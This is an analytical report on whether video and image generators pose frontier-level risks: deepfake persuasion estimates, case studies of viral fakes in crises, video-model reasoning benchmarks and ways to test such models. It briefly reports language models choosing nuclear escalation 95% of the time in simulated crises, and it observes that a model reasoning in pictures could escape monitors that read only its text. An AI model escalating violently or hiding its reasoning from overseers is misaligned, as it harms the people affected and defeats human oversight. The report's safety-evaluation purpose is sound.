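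None of these studies measured the effect of a generated video on a country, but their results allow a rough estimate. The number of people who are on the other side of a political question on election day because of a video is roughly

people changed = N × s × f × 2^(−t/h)

N is the number of viewers, s is the share who change sides in a survey experiment, and f is the fraction of that effect that remains outside a survey. The last term is the decay over t weeks, where h is the time it takes for half the effect to disappear.

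Adding Wittenberg and colleagues' results for political ads gives video an effect of 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15 standard deviations compared with nothing. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, that moves about 6% of viewers across the midpoint, so s = 0.06.

Velez and colleagues measured decay in a side experiment in which a chatbot presented a favourable view of social media. Its effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks, so 60% remained. If the decay continues at the same rate, the half-life h is about 4.1 weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found slightly faster decay.

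The least certain value is f. In the stealth experiment, Velez and colleagues estimated that users who encountered the chatbot's arguments moved by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Using f = 0.2 for video assumes that a clip in a feed loses as much persuasive force as a chatbot's passing remark, which is only a guess.

With 10 million viewers, three weeks before an election, the result is

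10,000,000 × 0.06 × 0.2 × 0.60 = 72,000 people

or 0.72% of the viewers. The earlier example of a fake-video campaign assumed 0.5%, which therefore looks possible. But the experiments behind the estimate measured views on issues, and votes for a candidate are usually harder to change, so 72,000 is probably too high as a number of votes. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | People changed |
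|---|---|
| None | 72,000 |
| Viewers react as they do in a survey (f = 1) | 360,000 |
| The video appears the day before the election, with no decay | 120,000 |
| The video appears 12 weeks before the election | 16,000 |
| Count only what video adds to the same message in text (s = 0.032) | 38,000 |
| 100,000 people see the video, not 10 million | 720 |

The size of the audience matters most, because it varies far more than anything else in the formula. Most influence campaigns reach almost nobody, while a clip shared by a famous politician can reach tens of millions. Timing and the choice between video and text affect the result much less. A developer that tested its generator before release could learn something about s but little about N.

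Cheap production could raise N if someone made thousands of clips and a few of them spread widely. This is the strongest argument from volume, and these studies don't rule it out. But the opposing side can do the same, and the effects of the two campaigns would partly cancel out. People also have limited time to watch, so each additional clip competes with the others for viewers.

### How large an effect would count as severe harm?

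No company or regulator appears to have said how large a change in beliefs would count as severe harm. Google's manipulation threshold, OpenAI's abandoned persuasion levels and the EU's Code of Practice all lack a figure.

Defining severe harm by its result, for example as any campaign that changes the winner of a national election, would make the definition depend on luck. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 of his voters switching to Al Gore would have reversed the result. By that standard, a video seen by 100,000 people could do severe harm in a close election, while one seen by 10 million could be harmless in an election that wasn't close.

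A definition based on the size of the effect would be easier to use before a release. It would have to state what share of a population changes its mind, for how long, and at what cost compared with existing methods. For instance, a company might set the threshold at a model that lets a small group change the minds of 2% of a country's voters for a month, at a tenth of the price of an ordinary advertising campaign. These numbers are illustrative, but testers could try to measure a model against them.

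On the available evidence, a video generator would probably not meet that illustrative standard. The estimated effect after three weeks is below 1% of the people who see the video, who are only part of the electorate. This conclusion applies to slow changes of opinion across a population. A fake could still do serious harm if a few commanders or traders believed it for ten minutes.

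## Could one fake set off a war, a panic or a crash?

A fake aimed at one president or a few trading desks doesn't need a mass audience, and it only has to work for a short time. But several things must go wrong in turn before it does severe harm. Once someone has made the fake, it has to reach people with the power to act, they have to believe it, every check has to fail or come too late, and they have to do something they can't undo. For a single fake, the chance of disaster is

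P(disaster) = P(reaches them) × P(believed) × P(checks fail) × P(irreversible act)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Because the numbers multiply, one very reliable safeguard can make up for several poor ones.

Very little stops anyone from making a fake. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly any actor in a conflict can now generate realistic audio and video of the other side's leaders. Filters on hosted generators do nothing about open-weight models. Moderators, aides and intelligence staff can stop a fake before it reaches a head of government, unless the leader sees it first on a phone. Viewers offer little protection either, because they are poor at spotting generated video. The better protections come later, from people and instruments that can check whether the event happened, and from rules that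 slow a decision down or make it reversible.

### How a fake could contribute to a nuclear launch

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) makes the strongest published case for concern. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without consulting anyone. A land-based missile reaches its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. American and Russian forces can also "launch on warning", firing as soon as they detect incoming missiles, so a leader may have only minutes to decide whether an attack is real.

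Officials use those minutes to look for confirmation. According to Dumbacher, they might check satellite data on military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. They could therefore take a fake video as evidence. In Dumbacher's examples, a leader watches a deepfake and then mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on American allies.

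This scenario is more plausible than a video starting a war by itself, because the fake only has to support an existing alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials put the odds of an attack at 1 to 100 and think a clip of an explosion is five times as likely to appear if the attack is real. One clip raises the odds to 5 to 100. If officials treat the clips as independent evidence, three raise the odds to 5³ = 125 to 100, which is better than even. But if one forger made all three, the officials have learned almost nothing.

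Large numbers of fakes could also do harm without convincing anybody. In an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Herb Lin argues that analysts must treat plausible false leads as potentially meaningful, so a flood of them uses up time and attention. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and choosing a response at only 15 to 30 minutes, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to under ten. It adds that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear.

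### What sensors can and can't check

The first argument against this fear is that a video on social media can't set off a nuclear warning system. The warnings come from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects in flight, and American operators look for agreement between the two before they treat a warning as genuine.

In November 1979, a training scenario ran by mistake on live computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations and found within minutes that no missiles were coming. Because the false attack appeared inside the warning system, it was far better placed to deceive them than any deepfake, but they still exposed it by checking independent sensors.

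A case from 1983 is less reassuring. A Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American strike, and Dumbacher credits the outcome to one supervisor, Stanislav Petrov, who judged that the alarm was false. But an American president does not have to launch on warning. Dumbacher notes that current policy allows waiting until a weapon has landed, and argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because enough of its forces would survive to retaliate.

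I find the sensor argument convincing for fakes that show missiles in the air, but much weaker for fakes about what a leader said or who caused an explosion, because radar can't settle either question. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed an invented news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and he reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious. A text-only fake had drawn a nuclear threat from a minister, although no missiles were moved.

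Sensors also can't help when the leader knows the claim is false. In October 2022, Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's argument that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike, while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops were trying to withdraw across the Dnipro River. The fakes were a pretext, so no one in Moscow had to believe them. Public exposure is the protection in such a case. The United States, Britain and France jointly rejected the allegation, and international inspectors who visited Ukrainian nuclear sites found no sign of a bomb.

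Experiments could show how often officials act on a fake before it is checked, but the best-known recent simulations did not test this. In a study from King's College London, language models played the leaders in international crises and resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, according to AI Frontiers. That result is weak evidence of how a human leader would react to a fabricated video. The article also mentions Chinese military wargames on deceiving an opponent's AI systems, but gives no results on escalation. A more useful exercise would put experienced officials in a simulated crisis, show some of them a fake, and vary how long the correction takes.

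### The Pentagon image and the stock market

Traders act faster than generals and with fewer checks. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture that supposedly showed smoke from an explosion near the Pentagon spread from Facebook to Twitter. RT, a Russian state outlet with more than three million followers, repeated the claim, and so did an account with a blue check mark that falsely appeared to belong to Bloomberg News, according to an Associated Press story carried by Dogwood, a Virginia news site.

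The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and quickly recovered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023). The picture did not show the Pentagon, and the local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30. Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, wrote that local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes.

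The market therefore moved before officials denied the claim. Snopes was cautious about the cause and said only that prices "happened to fall" 0.26% four minutes after one prominent user posted the claim. The only known official response was the denial, which the Pentagon's police force and the fire department issued jointly.

A drop of 0.3% was worth roughly $100 billion on paper, but almost all of that came back, and only people who sold during the dip lost money for good. If, to use invented figures, investors traded $10 billion of shares at an average of 0.15% below the proper price, the sellers lost

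$10,000,000,000 × 0.0015 = $15 million

A false post from a trusted account can move markets without a fake image. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell by nearly 1%, about three times as much as it did after the fake Pentagon image, and recovered within minutes. If the index drops 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes, which gives investors time to check the news.

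A bank run is a more worrying possibility, because a correction may not stop it. A depositor who knows a rumour is false still has a reason to withdraw if other people believe it. In 2019, false WhatsApp messages about Metro Bank, a British lender, caused queues at some of its London branches, but the bank survived. Deposit insurance removes the motive for most households but not for companies with large balances. A fake video of a bank's chief executive admitting insolvency might cause a run, but the run would have to spread to much of the banking system to approach the losses OpenAI counts as severe.

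### Surrenders and admissions that never happened

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers reportedly put the message on a Ukrainian news site and a television ticker, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

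Ukraine was ready for this, as its government had warned of exactly such a video on 2 March, according to The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering*. The fake was also crude, and Zelensky was free to answer it. In Fortune (2022), John Scott-Railton of the research group Citizen Lab gave both as reasons the fake failed, but warned against assuming that later attempts would be so badly made. Ukraine would have had neither protection against a better fake released while Zelensky was out of contact.

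The India-Pakistan clash of May 2025 was a harder test, because both countries have nuclear weapons and the fighting lasted only four days. India struck Pakistan on 7 May. The next day, a video spread in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News documented that two Indian newspapers, *The Statesman* and *Free Press Journal*, reported the admission as real and later took their articles down.

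Fact-checkers in both countries exposed the video within about a day, and it isn't known to have affected any military decision. Pakistan's commanders knew how many aircraft they had, but India's had less direct knowledge, so a fake admission could in principle have misled them about how the fighting was going.

Much of the other false material did not involve AI. Full Fact's *India-Pakistan misinformation circulates online following air strikes* traced pictures of burning buildings to Israeli strikes on Gaza in 2021. On 9 May, a large Hindi news channel falsely announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, according to Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*. A false invasion report on national television seems more dangerous than a deepfake on X, because officials on the other side are more likely to take it seriously.

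### The carrier that wasn't burning

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, produced far more synthetic footage. The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated posts in two weeks (Free Press Journal, *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict*). One clip of missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in over 300 posts and drew tens of millions of views, according to figures from the BBC's verification team cited by TechBriefly (2026). Grok sometimes identified fabricated footage as genuine when users asked about it (UNB, *AI-generated Iran war videos*).

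One of these fakes reached the American president. Videos appeared to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, and on 14 March an Iranian military spokesman claimed the ship had been "neutralized". On 16 March, Donald Trump told reporters he had called a general to ask why the carrier seemed to be burning down. He said the general replied that nobody had fired a bullet at it, according to the official transcript, *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2026).

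The fake therefore reached someone who could order military action and was at least convincing enough to prompt a call, but the check worked and no military order is known to have followed. Stone (2026), in *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, wrote that the episode raised serious questions about what the president believes on social media. The delay is also a concern, because Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, reported that American officials had said on 1 March that no Iranian missile came close to the ship. Trump did not give the date of the call, so it is unclear how long the denial had been public.

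This was also an unusually easy claim to check, since the navy can contact its own ship. The same was true of the faked surrender by Zelensky and the faked smoke at the Pentagon, where people nearby knew the facts. If a fake showed a massacre in disputed territory, or a secret order by an enemy commander, a leader would have nobody to call who could quickly confirm or deny it. These cases show that checks work when someone on the spot can answer quickly, but they are much weaker evidence about fakes where no one can.

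A leader who has learned to distrust video can make the opposite mistake and dismiss real footage as fake. In the same remarks, Trump dismissed footage of burning buildings in Tel Aviv, Qatar and Saudi Arabia as "all AI". Minutes later, he said that Iran had hit Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Both statements could be true of particular buildings, since there was both real damage and fake footage. DW, the German broadcaster, found that one video of a strike on Tel Aviv was AI-generated, although Iranian missiles had hit the city.

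Rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died spread after viewers decided that a real video from 13 March showed six fingers on one of his hands. He released several more videos to prove he was alive, but the speculation continued, according to Ward (2026) in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*. In a nuclear crisis, an adversary's doubt about who is alive and in command could matter more than any single fake.

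### Crowds and private messages

Crowds have weaker safeguards than armies because nobody is responsible for checking a report before people act on it. During the Iran war, a fake clip of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames spread while residents feared real attacks, though it is not known to have caused any deaths. Cruder material has led crowds to kill. In 2017 and 2018, mobs in India killed more than two dozen people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. One clip that circulated was a Pakistani child-safety film with its ending cut off. The killings happened in many separate incidents, and the total was far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

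Fakes sent in private may get past the checks that worked in these public cases, because journalists and rival governments never see them. In 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to senior officials. Cybersecurity teams confirmed the deception only later, according to The Cipher Brief. Calling the supposed sender back on a known number would expose such a fake however good it is, as it would have with the fake video call used to defraud Arup.

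### What a test before release could change

Most of the fakes in these cases did not need a powerful video generator.

| Fake | How someone appears to have made it | Could testing a new video generator have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zelensky's surrender, 2022 | A lip-synced face placed crudely on a still body | No |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | An image generator of the time | No |
| Pakistani general's admission, 2025 | Real footage with AI-altered sound | No |
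| Burning carrier, one version, 2026 | Footage from the video game Arma 3 | No |
| Missiles over Tel Aviv, 2026 | An AI video generator | Possibly, if no similar tool was available |

The sound was the part of the general's video that mattered. *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* (Alam, 2025) dated the underlying footage to December 2024. Duke found that the carrier clip had been online since June 2025, when someone used it for a similar false claim. It isn't known whether this was the version Trump saw.

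A rough calculation shows how little a more realistic generator might add. Suppose that a fake has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a decision-maker, a 50% chance of being believed, a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving every check and a 1 in 10 chance of then causing an irreversible act. The risk per fake is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 in 2 million

Suppose a new generator raises the chance that people believe a fake from 50% to 60%. The risk of a war, panic or crash then goes up by a fifth, and halving how often checks fail to catch the fake would more than cancel out the increase. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, realism affects only some of the steps between a fake and a disaster, and a forger who can't get the new model can use an older one.

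Lin's point about overloaded analysts is the best objection to this calculation. If thousands of fakes arrive at once, each is more likely to get past the checks, so mass generation could raise the risk even if no single clip is more convincing than before. But the number of fakes depends on every generator on the market, so a company can't learn that number by testing its own model.

A developer could still test whether its model defeats a check that older tools don't. Analysts often expose a fake by comparing it with other views of the same place. A generator that could produce matching clips from several angles, along with a satellite image, would make this much harder. Testers could give professional analysts sets of fakes from the new model and from existing tools, and measure how long they take to expose each set. If the new model's fakes took six hours instead of 20 minutes, it would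 provide real uplift to someone faking evidence in a crisis, even if ordinary viewers found its videos no more convincing.

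## Are video models becoming general reasoners and simulators?

The dangers considered so far involve a person, such as a novice in a laboratory, a voter or a general, looking at what a generator makes. Video models may be gaining two uses in which the video is only a means to an end. One is solving a problem by generating a video of the solution. The other is predicting the result of an action, so that a robot or software agent can plan with the prediction or train on it. Researchers call a model that makes such predictions a world model. Both uses would weaken OpenAI's 2024 argument that Sora had little to do with scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions.

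### Solving a maze by filming it

A user can give a video model a maze by supplying a picture of it as the first frame and asking for a clip in which a red circle slides along the path to a green one. The model's answer is the clip itself, which solves the maze if the red circle reaches the green one without crossing a wall. In a physical prediction task, the first frame shows a ball above some ramps, and the model answers by showing which container the ball lands in.

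*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this "chain-of-frames", after the chain of thought in which a language model writes out its intermediate steps. The comparison is loose because many video models remove noise from all the frames together, so the end of a clip forms at the same time as the beginning. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) cites an analysis of one such model, which kept several candidate solutions open in the early rounds of noise removal and eliminated all but one in later rounds. Some of the problem-solving therefore seems to happen before any frame is clear.

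Wiedemer and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, gave Veo 3 a total of 62 tasks for which it had no special training. They ran each task 12 times and judged the clips themselves. The results varied enormously:

| Task | Share of clips that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100% |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 100% |
| Use a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium | 92% |
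| The same, with nothing passing through the glass | 8% |
| Drive a robot to a marked area | 58% |
| Show each step of rolling a burrito | 25% |
| Pop numbered bubbles in the right order | 8% |
| Complete a grid puzzle by working out its rule | 8% |

In the walnut task, Veo 3 nearly always got the walnut out, but usually by breaking the laws of physics. The burrito task is the closest of these to visual procedural uplift. Veo 3 showed this familiar kitchen task correctly in one clip out of four, so its videos would be a poor way to learn laboratory procedures.

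The researchers also ran larger tests. Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5×5 grid at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released only about half a year earlier. Ten attempts make a model look more reliable than it is. If every attempt had the same 14% chance of success, the model would still solve a maze at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%

The true average success rate for one attempt is probably higher, because some mazes are easier than others. Extra attempts also help only someone who can recognise the right answer, which is easy with a maze but hard with an unfamiliar laboratory technique.

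Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite users' prompts before the video model receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this rewriter probably solved some of the tasks, such as a small Sudoku. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model of the time, could not reliably solve the mazes or two other important tasks from the picture alone.

### What the 2026 benchmarks add

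Newer tests confirm that the ability is real and improving, but the results depend heavily on how the task is presented. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on drawings in which a ball rolls down ramps into one of three containers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Veo 3.1 predicted the correct container in 41.3% of clips. When an image model redrew each scene as a photograph, with a billiard ball and wooden shelves in the same positions, Veo 3.1's accuracy rose to 59.3%, and Gemini Omni Flash's rose from 56.3% to 67.5%. Scenes with depth but unnatural textures mostly brought no clear improvement, so the gains seem to come from the realism.

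A company testing Veo 3.1 against a capability threshold would have underestimated it by 18 percentage points if it had used only abstract diagrams. Fixing this costs a fraction of the price of a video.

Users can also teach some video models by example. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer et al., 2026) tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 on eight kinds of task, with up to five solved examples in the prompt. The examples improved both models' results on most tasks. In one task, the model had to colour in particular objects throughout a video. A single coloured frame reduced Seedance 2.5's error from 83.5% to 50.8%, although specialised programs have an error of around 10%. The gains on reasoning puzzles were smaller and less consistent, and too many examples sometimes made a model mix up the scenes.

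The researchers compare this step with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that made learning from examples in a prompt famous. For a safety team, it would mean that a user's footage could bring out abilities the developer never tested. This is probably limited, since Hochlehnert and colleagues note that examples are thought to draw on what a model learned in training rather than give it entirely new capabilities.

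*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It scored more than 30 image and video generators from 0 to 1 on 100 kinds of visual puzzle, using fixed rules for each puzzle.

| Model | What it generates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Images, with text | 0.564 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Images, with text | 0.507 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Video | 0.499 |
| Kling 3.0 | Video | 0.392 |
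| Veo 3.1 | Video | 0.309 |
| Wan 2.2, as released | Video | 0.182 |
| Wan 2.2, after training on similar puzzles | Video | 0.670 |

The last two rows show the same open-weight model before and after further training. The trained version had the highest score of any model, though the researchers put it well below human level. Its lead came from the half of the test that used kinds of puzzle it had practised, where it scored 0.808. On the unfamiliar half it scored 0.532, slightly below Seedance 2.0 and clearly below Nano Banana Pro, neither of which the researchers had trained. The model had scored 0.207 on that half before the further training, so the training taught it some general skills, but much of the improvement came from practice at particular puzzles.

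More training examples may not close the remaining gap. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite*, an earlier version of the same project, performance levelled off as the researchers added examples. They suggest that current video model designs have fundamental limitations. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because they varied the amount of puzzle data for only one base model, and a larger or differently built model might level off much later.

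*WorldReasonBench* (2026) found that logic was difficult for every generator it tested, and that proprietary models had one of their clearest advantages in world knowledge. A video can also show the correct answer without simulating the physics accurately. In one clip that Hochlehnert and colleagues examined, Omni 1.1 put the ball in the right container, but the ball's speed differed substantially from that in a physics simulation. Results for hosted models may also become outdated quickly. In *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), Sora 2's highest scores came from a single run soon after launch, and its later scores were lower. The difference could reflect changes to the product or to how the researchers ran the test.

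### How far behind language models are they?

No published benchmark appears to have run the newest language models and the newest video models on the same tasks. The closest comparison is the 2025 maze test by Wiedemer and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text characters, but it fell behind on 9×9 mazes and struggled when it had to read the maze from a picture.

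That gave video models a small advantage on one kind of problem, and language models have improved a great deal since. Veo 3 scored its 8% on a single grid puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because language models can read these puzzles as rows of numbers, but there is little doubt that language models reason better than video models.

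Maze tests also make video models look more capable relative to language models than they are. A language model that can write code can write a short search program that solves a maze of any reasonable size almost instantly, without passing through walls. Language models also write much better plans for cyberattacks or experiments, and no result so far suggests that a video model would improve those plans.

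The case for video is more realistic for problems that are hard to put into words or code, such as how a cloth folds or whether a sofa fits through a door. But Veo 3 failed to plan the sofa move or show how to fold laundry. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that all their results are lower bounds, because a better prompt might succeed. The later gains from realistic pictures support this, though a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the true figure is.

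### Video as a rehearsal for robots

A robot that is about to push a cup needs some estimate of whether the cup will slide or tip over. A world model provides this by estimating

P(next frames | frames so far, action)

which means the probability of each possible continuation, given what the camera has recorded and what the robot does next. An ordinary video generator estimates something similar, but with a text prompt in place of the action. Developers can therefore turn one into a world model by training it further on footage paired with a robot's motor commands.

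A planner can then generate a clip for each action it is considering, score how each clip ends and carry out the best action. This would be very expensive with today's commercial generators. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite a price of $9.64 per minute of video for Omni 1.1. At that price, comparing 100 five-second clips would cost about $80 for a single decision. Robotics researchers therefore have good reason to use smaller open models, or to generate the video long before the robot acts.

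In a 2025 project called DreamGen, Nvidia researchers trained a video model on footage of a humanoid robot and had it generate clips of the robot doing things it had never done. A second model estimated which movements would have produced each clip, and the researchers trained the robot's controller on the clips and these estimates. The robot learned 22 new behaviours, although the researchers had real demonstrations only of it picking things up and putting them down. It did not perform the new behaviours reliably.

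Nvidia also publishes a family of open world models called Cosmos. In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), Kim and colleagues trained one of these to output a robot's movements directly. It succeeded in 98.5% of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and in 67.1% on the harder RoboCasa. Both tests run in simulation, without the wear and unexpected changes that a physical robot would face. A model that is useful for robots also isn't necessarily the best general predictor. In *WorldReasonBench*, a Cosmos model scored 34.4% on predicting how materials change, compared with 57.9% for a version of Veo 3.1.

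Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a world in real time as a user or an agent moves around in it. It produces 24 frames per second and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. The company placed SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in games, in these worlds and gave it goals to pursue. Google DeepMind has also used a version of Veo to predict how well different robot controllers would perform, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. One purpose was to look for unsafe behaviour in simulation, where it can't hurt anyone, so world models can reduce risk as well as add to it.

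OpenAI and Google both describe their consumer products as steps in this direction. When it launched Sora 2, OpenAI wrote that it was working towards "AI systems that can function in the physical world". Its main example was a missed basketball shot, which Sora 2 showed bouncing off the backboard. Earlier models tended to make the ball jump into the hoop because the prompt asked for a basket. OpenAI argued that a useful simulator has to model failure as well as success. A generated laboratory demonstration would also have to model failure to show a novice that a method doesn't work.

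Google wrote of Gemini Omni that it "reasons about what should happen next". Launch posts are advertising, and neither company gave measurements to support these descriptions. Omni's model card is more restrained, but it also describes a use beyond entertainment. Google DeepMind expects generated video to speed up robotics by supplying synthetic training data. The card mentions this only as a benefit and reports no frontier assessment that might have covered the use in robotics.

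### Which thresholds could such a model approach?

Video models could contribute to weapons development by helping to train laboratory robots. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology is to run the whole production cycle without a human. Something would have to control the equipment, and a controller trained on generated video could do that. Current robots are still very far from this kind of work. They are learning to handle household objects, and a laboratory that already has automated equipment can run it with ordinary software.

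World models could also speed up AI research, which both companies' policies track. A model that generates new worlds on request could give agents an almost unlimited supply of places to practice. But the thresholds concern AI that does the research itself or greatly accelerates it, and practice worlds are one input among many. They would probably matter most for robots and other agents that work in physical space, and least for the coding agents that already do a good deal of AI research.

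The manipulation threshold is different because the generator itself might meet it. Google's wording suits chatbots better than finished clips, but it would also fit a system that talks with someone in real time through a generated face. Such a system could combine a chatbot's persuasive arguments with whatever trust people place in a face and a voice. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the face makes the system more persuasive, though a company could run one quite easily by giving some people a conversation as text and others the same conversation as video.

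In the robot and research cases, most of the danger would lie in the agent, which chooses what to attempt and sends the commands. A world model has no goal of its own. Genie 3 received no information about SIMA's goal and only generated what followed from each movement. A company that tests the complete agent, with its world model attached, will therefore catch most of the danger. Testers could also run the same agent with a different simulator. If the agent does about as well, the first world model contributed little, but if it fails, that model provided something scarce and should have safeguards too.

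This works less well when different companies make the two parts. A developer who releases a video model's weights can't know who will connect it to a robot, and the robot's maker may have no frontier safety policy. The developer's own tests may also become outdated quickly. Xu and colleagues raised Wan 2.2's score from 0.182 to 0.670 with light fine-tuning and a single pass through their data. They were teaching it harmless puzzles, but the experiment shows how much an open model can change after release.

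### The sceptics and the merger

Stand-alone video generators in late 2026 do not seem close to causing severe harm. They make elementary mistakes, their best scores come from repeated attempts or from training on similar puzzles, and language models reason far better. This supports giving coding agents priority when staff are scarce.

It is a weaker reason to exclude them permanently. Veo went from solving 14% of small mazes to 78% in one version. If video models develop as language models did, as Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest they might, they are now about where language models were in 2020. OpenAI began treating language models as High capability in biology about five years later. The parallel may not hold, because much of the danger from language models comes from knowledge that people wrote down as text.

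A second group would reply that the comparison between video and language models will soon stop mattering, because companies are combining the two. Omni is one example, and Google plans to add images and audio to its output. If one model can produce text, images, video and speech, it will meet almost any definition of a frontier model, and nobody will be able to exclude it as a media generator.

The benchmark scores partly support this view. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Nano Banana Pro, an image generator built on a language model, did better than every proprietary video model, even though many of the puzzles involve movement. Merging with a language model currently looks like a faster way to gain capability than learning from video alone. The category would still be useful for specialised products, such as an app that animates photographs, and firms such as Runway and Kuaishou may keep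 selling generators that do nothing else.

A merged model could come under a policy and still not be tested properly if the testers read only its text. Xu and colleagues studied a model that alternates between writing and drawing to solve puzzles. Removing its written steps lowered its score from 0.638 to 0.533, while removing the intermediate pictures lowered it to 0.099. These were visual puzzles, so pictures were bound to matter, and the result may not carry over to chemistry or code. But safety teams often look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, and this model relied much more on its drawings.

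## What covering these models would take

A company could bring its media generators under its frontier safety policy without treating each one like a new language model. Depending on what a generator can plausibly do, the work could range from writing a one-page argument to running a trial with hundreds of people.

### From a written reason to a full assessment

The option that takes the least work is to publish a written reason for not testing, which might take a specialist a day. This would identify generators for which nobody can write a convincing reason, and it would give outsiders a claim to check. It would miss any danger the writer didn't think of. A reason can also go out of date, so it should list the changes that would mean it no longer applies. OpenAI used the argument that image models can't write and run code to leave them out of its cybersecurity tests in April 2026, but not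 in September. The reason for not testing a stand-alone video generator could stop applying as soon as the company connects the generator to a language model or releases its weights.

Relying on the base model's results takes almost no extra work once the company has tested that model. This would cover every image generator built on a language model that the company treats as High in biology, but it would miss any risk that image generation adds. Google DeepMind could support its statement that an image model was "likely to perform similarly" by giving the image model and its base model the same 50 questions and publishing the scores.

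A short screening test goes one step further. Google's lighter check on updated models can already include "light-weight versions" of its early warning evaluations. OpenAI's biology exam for ChatGPT Images 2.5 was also a screening test and probably took few resources to run, but drawing earned no credit.

An expert could fill that gap by looking through a sample of infographics, though a small sample proves little. If the expert finds nothing useful in n pictures, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as about

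3 ÷ n

at the usual 95% confidence. A hundred harmless pictures are therefore compatible with a rate of 3%, and ruling out 1% takes 300. At three minutes a picture, that is 15 hours of an expert's time.

A full assessment would add attacks on a version of the model without refusals, tests of the whole product with search and planning switched on, and a trial with people. This is the only option that measures uplift directly. It would take months and could still miss a use that nobody tried. It might also finish too late, since OpenAI released three versions of its image generator between April and November 2026. One trial for each major advance seems more realistic than one for each release.

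### A trial with and without pictures

A company deciding whether to release a generator needs to know what the generator adds for people who already have a chatbot and a search engine. A trial could test this with a harmless procedure, like the four-group experiment proposed earlier, but it would need only two groups.

Researchers would recruit people with a basic technical background but no laboratory training, which fits OpenAI's definition of a novice. Everyone would have a day to work, with web search and the same text model. A randomly chosen half would also get an image or video generator and an hour's practice with it. At the end, each participant would type up a plan and lay out the equipment for one step. Staff would photograph the layout, because a purely visual improvement might not show up in a typed plan. An expert who didn't know which group each participant was in would judge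 from both whether the attempt would have worked.

Suppose that 20% of the text group would pass, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. The formula for comparing two success rates gives

n = 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 135

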